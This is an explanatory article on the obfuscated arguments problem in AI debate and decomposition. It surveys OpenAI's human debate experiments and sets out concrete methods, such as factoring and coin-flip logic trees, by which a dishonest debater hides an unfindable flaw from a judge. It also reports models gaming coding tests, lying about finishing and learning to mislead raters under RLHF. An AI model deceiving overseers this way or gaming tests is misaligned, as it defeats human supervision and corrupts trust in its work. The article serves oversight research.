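# The obfuscated arguments problem in debate and decomposition

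## How are debate and decomposition supposed to let people check what they cannot follow?

Debate and recursive decomposition are two proposed methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers no person can check directly. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, normally a person, picks the winner. In recursive decomposition, a person and an AI split a hard question into easier ones, answer those, and combine the answers. Both belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. Both also face the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest AI may be able to build an argument that every expert knows is wrong somewhere but whose flaw nobody can find in a reasonable time.

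### Why human grading runs out

An AI model can learn a task through a training procedure that scores its outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the reward signal. In Go, it comes from the rules of the game. For code it can often come from a set of test cases, and for mathematics from a proof checker. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count automatic rewards of this kind among the core drivers of recent progress in AI.

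Most useful work has no such checker, so developers rely on human raters. The raters compare or grade outputs, and the reward comes from their grades or from a model trained to predict them. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", where raters cannot do this. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's quick judgement may be far from the best one, and waiting to see how the system performs yields one data point after ten years.

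Li and colleagues give a more current case, an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many small decisions, and some of the rules are unwritten. For example, a careful researcher does not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one. If the agent did this, a grader who read only the finished paper would be unlikely to notice.

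Imperfect grading does more than slow training down, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, including wrong answers that the grader mistakes for right ones. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, giving people three to ten minutes to judge a model's output. RLHF made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task.

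Those models were weak by present standards, but the mechanism does not depend on weakness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training for approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. It also cites developers' findings that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors of that sort fairly easily, but such errors will be harder to catch when the work is more difficult.

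### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed improving the reward signal by having a second AI look for faults. Both debaters see a question and each state an answer, then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the verdict becomes the training reward. The two debaters can be copies of a single model, which keeps them equal in skill. The original version doesn't assign sides, so both may give the same answer if both expect it to win.

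"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering the question of where to go on vacation, one saying Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters don't mention many other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer, because switching to a new line of argument concedes the old one.

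The full reason for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. One path can be enough because each debater gains by steering toward the weakest spot in the other's case. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot say which opening move is best but can watch two strong players play on from it and count the score at the end. How much the judge can infer depends on the debaters' skill. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms. The goal is to train a model through many debates until its safest way to win is to give an answer that stands up to a competent critic. A user can then ask for the answer and skip the argument. People don't have to judge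 every training debate, since another model can learn to predict their verdicts.

Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treated whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Their small first test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters, although one debater was always arguing for a wrong digit. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about their colour, so the test leaves out most of what makes human arguments hard to judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*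 (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges and found that their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. It found no gain from a single AI adviser.

### Ten choices for a thousand steps

A short debate can settle a long argument only if there is an orderly way to get from the whole argument to one small part. Debaters do this by recursion, treating the argument as a tree. The main claim is at the root, with subclaims that support it, further subclaims under those, and leaves at the bottom that are simple enough for the judge to decide. The debaters argue about only one disputed subclaim, then one disputed part of that, and so on until they reach a leaf. Whoever is right about the leaf wins the debate.

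Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, the debaters are asked how many primes there are among the 1,024 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The right answer is 172, but the dishonest debater says 173. It must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and it says 97 and 76. The judge can see that these add up to 173. But if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the honest debater knows that the upper half holds only 75 primes, so it picks that half. The dishonest debater splits its count of 76 into 38 and 38, and the honest debater again picks the upper part, where the true count is 37. After ten such choices the range has shrunk to one number, and the dishonest debater has to claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge can settle the debate by dividing 1,001 by 7, which gives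 143.

Ten choices are enough because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. Doubling the number of leaves adds one choice, so an argument with a million leaves needs about twenty, and one with a billion needs about thirty. The judge adds a few pairs of numbers and checks one leaf.

This works only if the honest debater always knows which half is wrong. A debater that knows the total is false but not where the error is has to guess at every fork. With one bad leaf among 1,024, ten random guesses reach it in one debate out of 1,024 on average. In the others, the judge inspects a sound leaf and the wrong answer wins. Barnes and colleagues stated explicitly that their rules relied on the honest debater being able to locate the error, since an argument counted as correct when the opponent could not exhibit a flaw in it.

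### Splitting questions without an opponent

Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, a related idea of Christiano's that uses the same kind of tree without the contest. Christiano and colleagues describe a loop in which a person thinks of subquestions that would help answer a question, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in one step. In the next round it supplies better subanswers, so the person and the copies together stay a little ahead of the model, which keeps learning to match them. For the transit system, the first subquestions might concern each design's usefulness, cost and risks, and each of these splits further. In a test on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, a model trained this way learned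 almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split up the questions, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split up messier problems.

The non-profit Ought studied decomposition under the name factored cognition. Its introductory guide, *Factored Cognition*, defines this as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. In the version Ought presented in 2018, each participant gets one question, a scratchpad and perhaps fifteen minutes, sees nothing of the rest of the problem, and can send subquestions to other participants who work under the same limits. Long multiplication works well because it reduces to smaller multiplications and a sum. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook is much harder to split up this way, because readers normally reach it after long practice that a participant can't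 get in fifteen minutes. Ought considered it an open question how much human thinking could be done this way. Decomposition has no opponent, so the person who combines the subanswers depends on their being right, whereas a debate judge depends on the other debater to attack wrong ones.

### What a weak judge can decide in theory

To work out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues turned to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In this field, a computation usually counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school is efficient in this sense, since it takes roughly n² small steps, and numbers twice as long take four times the work. Trying every combination on a lock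 with n dials is not, because each extra dial multiplies the work by ten.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard that proof may be to find. One such problem is deciding whether any setting of n switches satisfies a long list of conditions, each joining three switches in the form "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 11 is on". There are 2ⁿ settings to search, but a single pass down the list can confirm that a given setting works. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this example for what an AI could prove to a person with no opponent present.

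PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. An example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go, on a board of any size, when the rules cap the number of moves at some polynomial in that size. A computer can check every line of play and reuse the same memory for each, so it needs only polynomial memory, though it can take exponential time. Nobody knows how to give a short proof, in general, that the first player can force a win. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so it could be exponentially long when written out.

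Two more terms, given here as Li and colleagues state them, describe what a debate has to achieve. Completeness means that a debater with a correct answer can win, whatever the opponent does. In the prime-counting example, a debater that says 172 and splits every range truthfully wins because its opponent has no false leaf to steer toward. Soundness means that a debater with an incorrect answer cannot expect to win, whatever it tries. A debater that says 173 loses because its opponent can follow the error down to one number. Neither property is enough alone. For example, a judge who always rules for the first speaker satisfies completeness, but also lets a first speaker with an incorrect answer win.

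The theorem of 2018 replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. For every problem in PSPACE, Irving and colleagues showed, one can choose such an H so that a debate with polynomially many statements, in which both sides play optimally, gives the right answer. The proof starts from the judge alone, who computes H(q) for a question q and can settle only problems solvable in polynomial time. Now let one AI offer a piece of evidence x. The answer is "yes" if there is an x for which H(q, x) comes out true, and that is NP. Add an opponent with a reply y, and the condition becomes

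∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or in words: there is an opening statement that stands up to every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" for the first debater and another "for all" for the second. By a textbook result, every problem in PSPACE takes the form of such a formula with polynomially many alternations, and a debate is that formula played as a game. The judge may not even have to read much of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in theory, a judge can decide correctly after looking at very little of the transcript.

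Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues add that even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. This seems right, and it applies to every theorem of this type.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power while the judge is limited to polynomial time, and this assumption matters more for obfuscated arguments. An unlimited debater always knows which half of the range is wrong, because it can count the primes. If the range grows from 1,024 numbers to all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate still needs only about 200 choices. But the best method for counting primes exactly that Irving and colleagues could cite would take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Any debater that can be built has limited computing power, so it may have no way to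 tell which half to pick.

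## How did the problem come to light in human debates?

OpenAI tested debate in 2019 and 2020 with people playing both the AI debaters and the judge. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano worked on the experiments in both years, and Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving worked on them in 2019. Barnes and colleagues described the 2019 work in a February 2020 report, and Barnes and Christiano described the later work in *Debate update*, published in December 2020.

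The team reasoned that rules that let a layperson get honest answers from human experts might also work with AI systems. If human experts could beat the rules, a more capable AI probably could too. Debates were also easy to stage. Barnes told Filan (2021) that acting out a decomposition into 30 questions takes 30 people, because each person may see only one piece, while a debate over the same tree of questions takes two debaters and a judge.

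### A book of physics puzzles

The debaters knew physics well and the judges did not. Most of the questions came from Lewis Epstein's *Thinking Physics* (1995), a book of short puzzles that need little calculation and often have surprising answers. One of the team's favourites was about an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and melting hardly changes the ice's weight.

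The team looked for questions that debaters could answer reliably, that careful judges often got wrong, and that no single argument would settle. They gave up on a question about slinkies because nobody on the team could explain the behavior that videos clearly showed, and they didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only evidence for an answer was an observation.

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then read the transcripts and picked a winner. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, and the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably,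 even when a very capable judge spent about an hour on one.

After this the team dropped the statistical comparison and instead aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. They mostly debated among themselves, looking for a way to win dishonestly, changing the rules to stop it, and then looking for another.

In August 2020 Barnes posted a call for volunteers to play the dishonest side. It asked for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception", and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would debate trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour, through a web interface, and the judges would get five minutes for the final round. If the rules held up, the team planned to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

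Workers from Positly, another recruitment site, still judged poorly, which Barnes and Christiano attributed partly to inattention and weak reasoning. They added a screening test and accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition made sure that the debate questions would still be hard for the judges.

The puzzles could be unclear, and the team didn't want debates to depend on what a question meant, so they let debaters consult a "question-definer" who could explain the wording. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judge and could read similar puzzles from the same set, but didn't see the debate or the answer.

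The reports describe in detail how people cheated and which rule the team wrote in response. But neither gives the number of debates, the judges' accuracy or the share of debates that the dishonest side won, so a reader can't tell how close the final rules came to the 90% target. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work.

### Rules against cheating

The first trouble was that dishonest debaters evaded questions. In one debate about floating ice, a debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking a question of their own. A judge reading free text couldn't easily keep track of which points a debater had answered. Barnes argued to Filan that better reading skills would not have been enough. When two physicists accuse each other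 of a mistake, they know which accusation to look into, but a layperson listening to them doesn't.

The team replaced free text with rounds. Under the rules of February 2020, both debaters simultaneously made two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objected to each other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate. Because both sides had to build a case, the dishonest debater could no longer frame the problem misleadingly and leave the honest one only to attack that framing. The judge could also assume that at least one debater never lied, so a single proven lie was enough to decide the debate.

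With rounds in place, a dishonest debater could still mislead while saying only true things. For example, in another of Epstein's puzzles, a ball on a string coasts in a large circle, and it speeds up when someone pulls the string in to make the circle smaller. A debater could deny this by arguing that the string pulls the ball toward the centre, and that a pull at right angles to the motion changes only its direction. Both claims are true, so the honest debater gains nothing by disputing either. But together they don't show that the ball's speed stays the same, because the ball moves inward as the string shortens, so the pull is no longer at right angles to its path. Barnes and Christiano added a "meta-debate" to every round, which asks which answer is better given everything said in that round. The honest debater could choose to debate that question and explain why the claims didn't support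 the conclusion.

The researchers also had debaters give competing answers to a question, with the judge deciding which was better, instead of debating whether a claim was true. Some claims are hard to call true or false. "The king of France is bald" is one, because France has no king, and many ordinary claims have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Ambiguous wording was harder to deal with. One dishonest argument about the ice was roughly that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. "Its displacement" can mean the space that the ice alone takes up below the waterline, which does increase but doesn't make the water spill. It can also mean the space taken up by the ice and the trapped air together. An increase in that would make the water spill, but it doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used the first meaning when the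 honest debater disputed the increase, and the second when the honest debater disputed the spilling. Explaining this switch to the judge in 250 characters didn't work reliably. Displacement is a fairly simple idea, and the team expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar ones.

The answer was cross-examination, which grew out of a suggestion by Chelsea Voss. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater can then attack the step from displacement to spilling if the copy says that displacement means the ice alone, or the claimed increase if it says ice and air. A debater that answers at random to avoid this will contradict itself when the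 opponent asks several times, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debates needed substitutes. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could return to the point where the disputed term first came up and continue differently from there. This required some good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. In another version, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered in the debater's place, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant. In theory, cross-examination also extends what debate between AIs with unlimited computing power can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose shortest known proofs are exponentially long.

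The rules must also settle which disputed claim to pursue next. When a randomly selected debater made this choice, a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time they were selected, and the debate might never reach a leaf. This could be enough for the dishonest debater, because a training method is useless if all its debates end in draws. The team's solution was to ask both debaters after each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to pick the next claim. If only one is willing, that debater picks; if both are, one is selected at random; if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and win them all back at the end, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

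Uncertainty was still a problem, because honest experts are often unsure and a rule that simply rewards the better answer penalizes them for admitting it. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. If the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest debater will look better 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore moved to a proper scoring rule, which awards points so that debaters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6.

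The last of these changes dealt with claims that depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and that together they rule out the correct answer. The honest debater has good independent reasons for the correct answer, so they know that A and B can't both be true, but they don't know which is false. If they give each claim a 50% chance of being true, they seem to accept a 25% chance that both are. Under a rule called conditioning, they can give A a 50% chance and say that B has a 0% chance if A is true. This lets them express what they know, but they still don't know which claim to attack.

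### Sure of the answer, unable to find the mistake

The team had already met that difficulty in 2019, in a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes was playing both sides. She believed that without friction the two jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one jet would reach farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure, which should push its water farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was wrong.

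Barnes and colleagues didn't want the judge to prefer the perpetual-motion argument because it is shorter and seems more convincing. The judge would then have to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which debate was meant to avoid, especially in subjects the judge doesn't understand. They listed the difficulty among their open concerns as the "long computation problem", and expected a dishonest debater to use it to force a draw.

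By December it had become their main result. Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for the iceberg, the ball on a string and a third puzzle, which Epstein calls "Switch". In this puzzle, a streetcar coasts without friction around a large circular track and then switches to a smaller one. Unlike the ball, it doesn't speed up, because the rails push it only sideways, however tightly they curve. A sideways push changes the streetcar's direction but not its speed.

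An ordinary wrong argument would be that the streetcar speeds up for the same reason as the ball. The ball speeds up because its angular momentum, which is its mass times its speed times its distance from the centre, stays constant as the circle shrinks. A debater who knows mechanics can see that the step of assuming the same for the streetcar is wrong, because the force from the rails doesn't point at the centre of the circle when the streetcar changes tracks, so its angular momentum changes. The honest debater would focus the debate on that step and win.

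The tree that Barnes and Christiano built for the streetcar offers no such target. It begins with the answer "It speeds up" and supports it with two subquestions. The dishonest debater answers yes to both, and together these answers are supposed to imply the conclusion. Further subquestions then support each answer. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so something beneath it must be wrong. But knowing that rails push sideways tells them little about a chain of claims that approaches the problem differently. At each fork, the mistake could be in either branch, so they can only divide their doubt evenly.

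Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees except by checking every node. One reader of their post noticed that in the tree for the ball, the honest debater's probabilities were those that someone would give if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, but the team had not tested this systematically.

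The honest side may not win with the correct two-sentence explanation, because it is enough only for someone who already knows what a force is and why only part of it can change an object's speed. The judge knows neither, and a dishonest opponent can dispute every step of explaining them. Barnes and Christiano's honest tree for the streetcar had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. An honest tree for the iceberg had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost at one of its nodes, and repairing that node would have meant going back to discuss every force on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

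The two sides disagreed only slightly at the bottom of the streetcar tree. At the leaf where they were furthest apart, one gave the claim a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. Barnes and Christiano noted that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, and thought this was probably unreasonable to ask. For example, if the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, a logarithmic scoring rule favours the honest debater only when the judge is more than about 98.9% sure that the claim is true. Few people are that sure about a statement in an unfamiliar subject, even when it is correct. The judge's uncertainty therefore protected the dishonest argument and also made the honest one hard to defend at its leaves.

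Barnes and Christiano called this dishonest kind of argument an obfuscated argument. By their definition, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are. A few flawed steps are enough to make the argument invalid, and the argument is too large for any simple search to be likely to find one. The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

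A dishonest debater can also claim that a long, correct argument contains a flaw they can't locate. The honest debater could answer that an opponent who knew of a real flaw would be able to point to it. If the judge believed this, the opponent's failure to find one would count in the argument's favour. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to the definition the condition that the honest debater can't convince the judge of this claim. The claim may not be true, or the honest debater may know it only from long experience, which is hard to convey in a debate.

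The researchers had no fix. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### An old worry in ordinary language

The possibility was already known in theory. Irving and colleagues had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and some years before the December report, Irving and others had pointed out that the best strategy in a debate might be too hard for any real debater. The standard examples were mathematical, such as a false claim that a very large number has no factors, and a judge could perhaps learn to recognise and reject such arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote that their only new observation was that a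 dishonest debater can frequently create the same situation in natural language, in a way that is hard to distinguish from honest play. This suggested a general strategy for winning with wrong answers, whereas the earlier examples might have been special cases.

It is less clear how well the debates support "frequently". As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied. Barnes was more careful when she spoke to Filan a few months later. She said the team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a person could get good at producing them with practice. They had not "robustly experimentally shown" this or established it in a way that should necessarily convince other people. The published trees show that someone can write an argument of this kind about an everyday subject, but not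 how often one would get past an expert who had not seen it before, or how often a judge would be fooled by it.

The experiments could also have made the strategy look weaker than it is. Barnes and Christiano suggest in their post that AI models might be able to use it even if people aren't naturally very good at it. The choice of subject may have mattered too. Barnes said that in mechanics she could sometimes sense that an argument looked odd, for example because it used forces where reasoning about energy is usually simpler. In quantum physics she would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, which is closer to the position of someone judging an AI that knows much more than they do.

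Obfuscated arguments also appeared in the free-text debates, but it was hard to tell how much they helped dishonest debaters there, because those debaters could also dodge questions or change the meaning of a word. Barnes thought new rules had dealt with problems like these, but she did not think another rule would deal with obfuscated arguments. She told Filan that they made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

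## How is an argument with an unfindable flaw built?

A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument by replacing a question that both debaters can answer with subquestions that neither can. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe this as a strategy that takes little effort but leaves the honest opponent with an intractable problem, one that no known method can solve in a feasible time. Li and colleagues note that finding the flawed subproblem can take far more computation than writing the subproblems down. Arithmetic is the clearest example of why this happens. It is much less clear that a debater can do the same for any claim it chooses.

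### Hiding a factor

Showing that a large number has factors is far easier than finding them. By a theorem of Fermat's, if an odd number p is prime, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. But 2⁸⁰⁵⁰, for example, leaves a remainder of 2,274 when divided by 8,051, so 8,051 can't be prime. The calculation takes only twelve squarings and eight doublings, because one can keep just the remainder after each step. It proves that 8,051 has factors but doesn't identify them.

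Suppose a dishonest debater falsely claims that 8,051 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90, so the debater only has to argue that no number from 2 to 89 divides 8,051. It splits this into two claims, one covering 2 to 45 and the other 46 to 89, and keeps splitting until each claim covers a single number. The judge can check any of these single-number claims with one division.

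The honest debater knows from the Fermat test that one of the intervals must contain a factor, but the test doesn't help it work out which one. With a number this small, it can try all 24 primes up to 89. It finds that 83 times 97 is 8,051, picks the interval from 46 to 89, and wins.

This soon stops working, because adding two digits to the number makes the range about ten times as long. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two very large primes. An ordinary computer can run the Fermat test on it in a fraction of a second. In their example, the dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The debater chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true. If the debaters consider only numbers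 up to the square root, exactly one of the claims is false.

Finding the false one amounts to factoring RSA-2048. If the honest debater could always tell which side of X the factor was on, it could keep halving the remaining range, and after about a thousand steps only the factor would be left. Any quick way to choose the right branch is therefore also a quick way to factor, and no publicly known method is fast enough. Guessing would almost certainly fail, because the tree has more than 10³⁰⁰ leaves.

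The argument holds only as long as factoring stays hard, and factoring advanced rapidly in 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 binary digits, or bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis used Claude to factor the 896-bit RSA-896. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives both factors, which anyone can check with one multiplication. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind then found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

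RSA-2048 itself was still far too hard to factor. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the question, listed it as unbroken on 1 December 2026. The site estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896 with the best known method, and attributes the year's records to faster engineering, not new mathematics. However, on 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new discovery that affects encryption algorithms now in use. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre would not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the discovery concerns factoring.

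Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. If someone found a method about as fast as the Fermat test, the honest debater could pick the right interval every time, and a dishonest debater would have to use some other hard problem. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to defeat debate. They included it as a simple illustration, and few of the claims people want to settle by debate are about a number's divisors.

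### One false claim among 1,024

A dishonest debater can use formal logic to defend any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that both sides consider equally likely to be true or false, then claims both A and "A implies F" (written A ⇒ F), which together would prove F. In formal logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, but a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

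For example, F could be the claim that the water level rises when a floating ice cube melts, and A the claim that a certain digit of π, too far along for anyone to have computed, is even. The dishonest debater says that the digit is even, and that if it is, the water rises. The honest debater knows that the water doesn't rise, but can't infer from this whether the digit is even.

The debater then splits each claim again. To defend A, it picks a new coin flip B and claims

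B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.

To defend A ⇒ F, it picks another coin flip C and claims

C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

With the longer form, both supporting claims are true whenever A is true, because any statement implies a true one. If the tree used the shorter defense of A, B and B ⇒ A, then B could be false even when A was true, which would give the honest debater an extra false claim to find.

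The three coin flips decide which of the four claims is false:

| A | Next coin flip | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

If A is true, both claims in support of A are true and A ⇒ F is false. If C is also true, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) leads from something true to something false, so it is false. The longer claim beside it starts from something false, so it is true. If C is false, their truth values are swapped. If A is false, A ⇒ F is true, so both claims in support of it are true, and which of the other two is false depends on B in the same way. Each row of the table depends on two independent coin flips, so each of the four claims has a 1/4 chance of being the false one.

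The debater can keep splitting claims to any depth. Splitting a true claim in this way gives two true claims, and splitting a false claim gives one true and one false. Each level therefore doubles the number of claims, but only one is false. After k levels there are 2ᵏ leaves, and each is equally likely to be the false one. With ten levels, the honest debater can say only that any given leaf is about 99.9% likely to be true.

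A judge who checks m different leaves at random finds the false one with probability m/2ᵏ. With ten levels and 50 checks, this is 50/1,024, or just under 5%. If the judge initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being flawed and all 50 leaves turned out to be true, the judge should still put the chance of a flaw at about 49%. With twenty levels, a judge who checks 50 leaves has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of finding the false one.

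Choosing the leaves more cleverly doesn't help. Li and colleagues proved a general limit that covers this case, in which the conclusion needs every leaf to be true. However a checker picks its m leaves, it accepts some flawed version of the argument almost as often as the sound version, with a difference of at most m/2ᵏ. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest debater's help. The proof assumes that each leaf is a different question, since otherwise one check could settle many leaves, and that the checker can learn about a leaf only by putting it to the judge.

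However, logic alone doesn't provide leaves that a judge can decide. Splitting the claims makes them longer but no simpler, and to decide B ⇒ A a judge still needs to know something about A or B. If the judge could look up whether A was true, the honest debater could too. By using one such lookup at each fork to choose the correct half of the tree, the debater would reach the false leaf in ten steps. The flaw stays hidden only if the leaves are easy to check and the statements above them are not. Factoring meets this condition, because one division tests one candidate but no quick calculation can determine which half of the range contains the factor. The logical construction spreads a single error evenly over many claims, but a debater still has to find suitable claims about the subject in dispute.

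### A recipe for ordinary language

A judge would soon ask what the digits of π have to do with melting ice, so Barnes and Christiano describe a similar method that uses claims about the subject itself. The debater starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that a debater allowed to assume it could use it to support the answer, even though it is false. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports these arguments in the same way.

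The claim B ⇒ A from the logical construction fits this description. It is certain to be true if A is true, and has a 50% chance of being true if A is false.

Suppose a city is choosing between a rail line to its northern suburbs and a citywide bus network. The buses would carry more passengers, and both debaters know this because they have seen the results of many similar projects. The dishonest debater has to argue for the rail line, so it offers the subclaim that most of the city's new commuters will settle in the north. If the rail line really would carry more passengers, this would probably be part of the reason, but the subclaim could easily be true or false if the rail line wouldn't.

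The honest debater now has to decide whether the mistake is in the forecast about commuters or in the step from that forecast to the number of passengers. Its knowledge of similar projects doesn't help, because that knowledge covers only the final result. Whichever part the honest debater attacks, the dishonest debater has another subclaim to support it. It might support the forecast with a claim about where housing will be cheapest, or the step to passenger numbers with a claim about how many northern commuters would give up their cars.

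Barnes and Christiano expect that after many rounds, the debater will either be defending something true or have collected so many false but relevant assumptions that it can easily defend a false claim. Debaters used the same tactic to build the physics trees in the human debates.

### When the recipe might fail

The construction depends heavily on debaters doing little better than chance when they pick which subclaim is false. With ten forks, guessing almost never reaches the false leaf. A debater that knows a little about the subject and picks the right branch 70% of the time reaches it in 2.8% of debates. At 90% accuracy, the debater reaches it in 35% of debates, and three independent debates would expose the error about 72% of the time.

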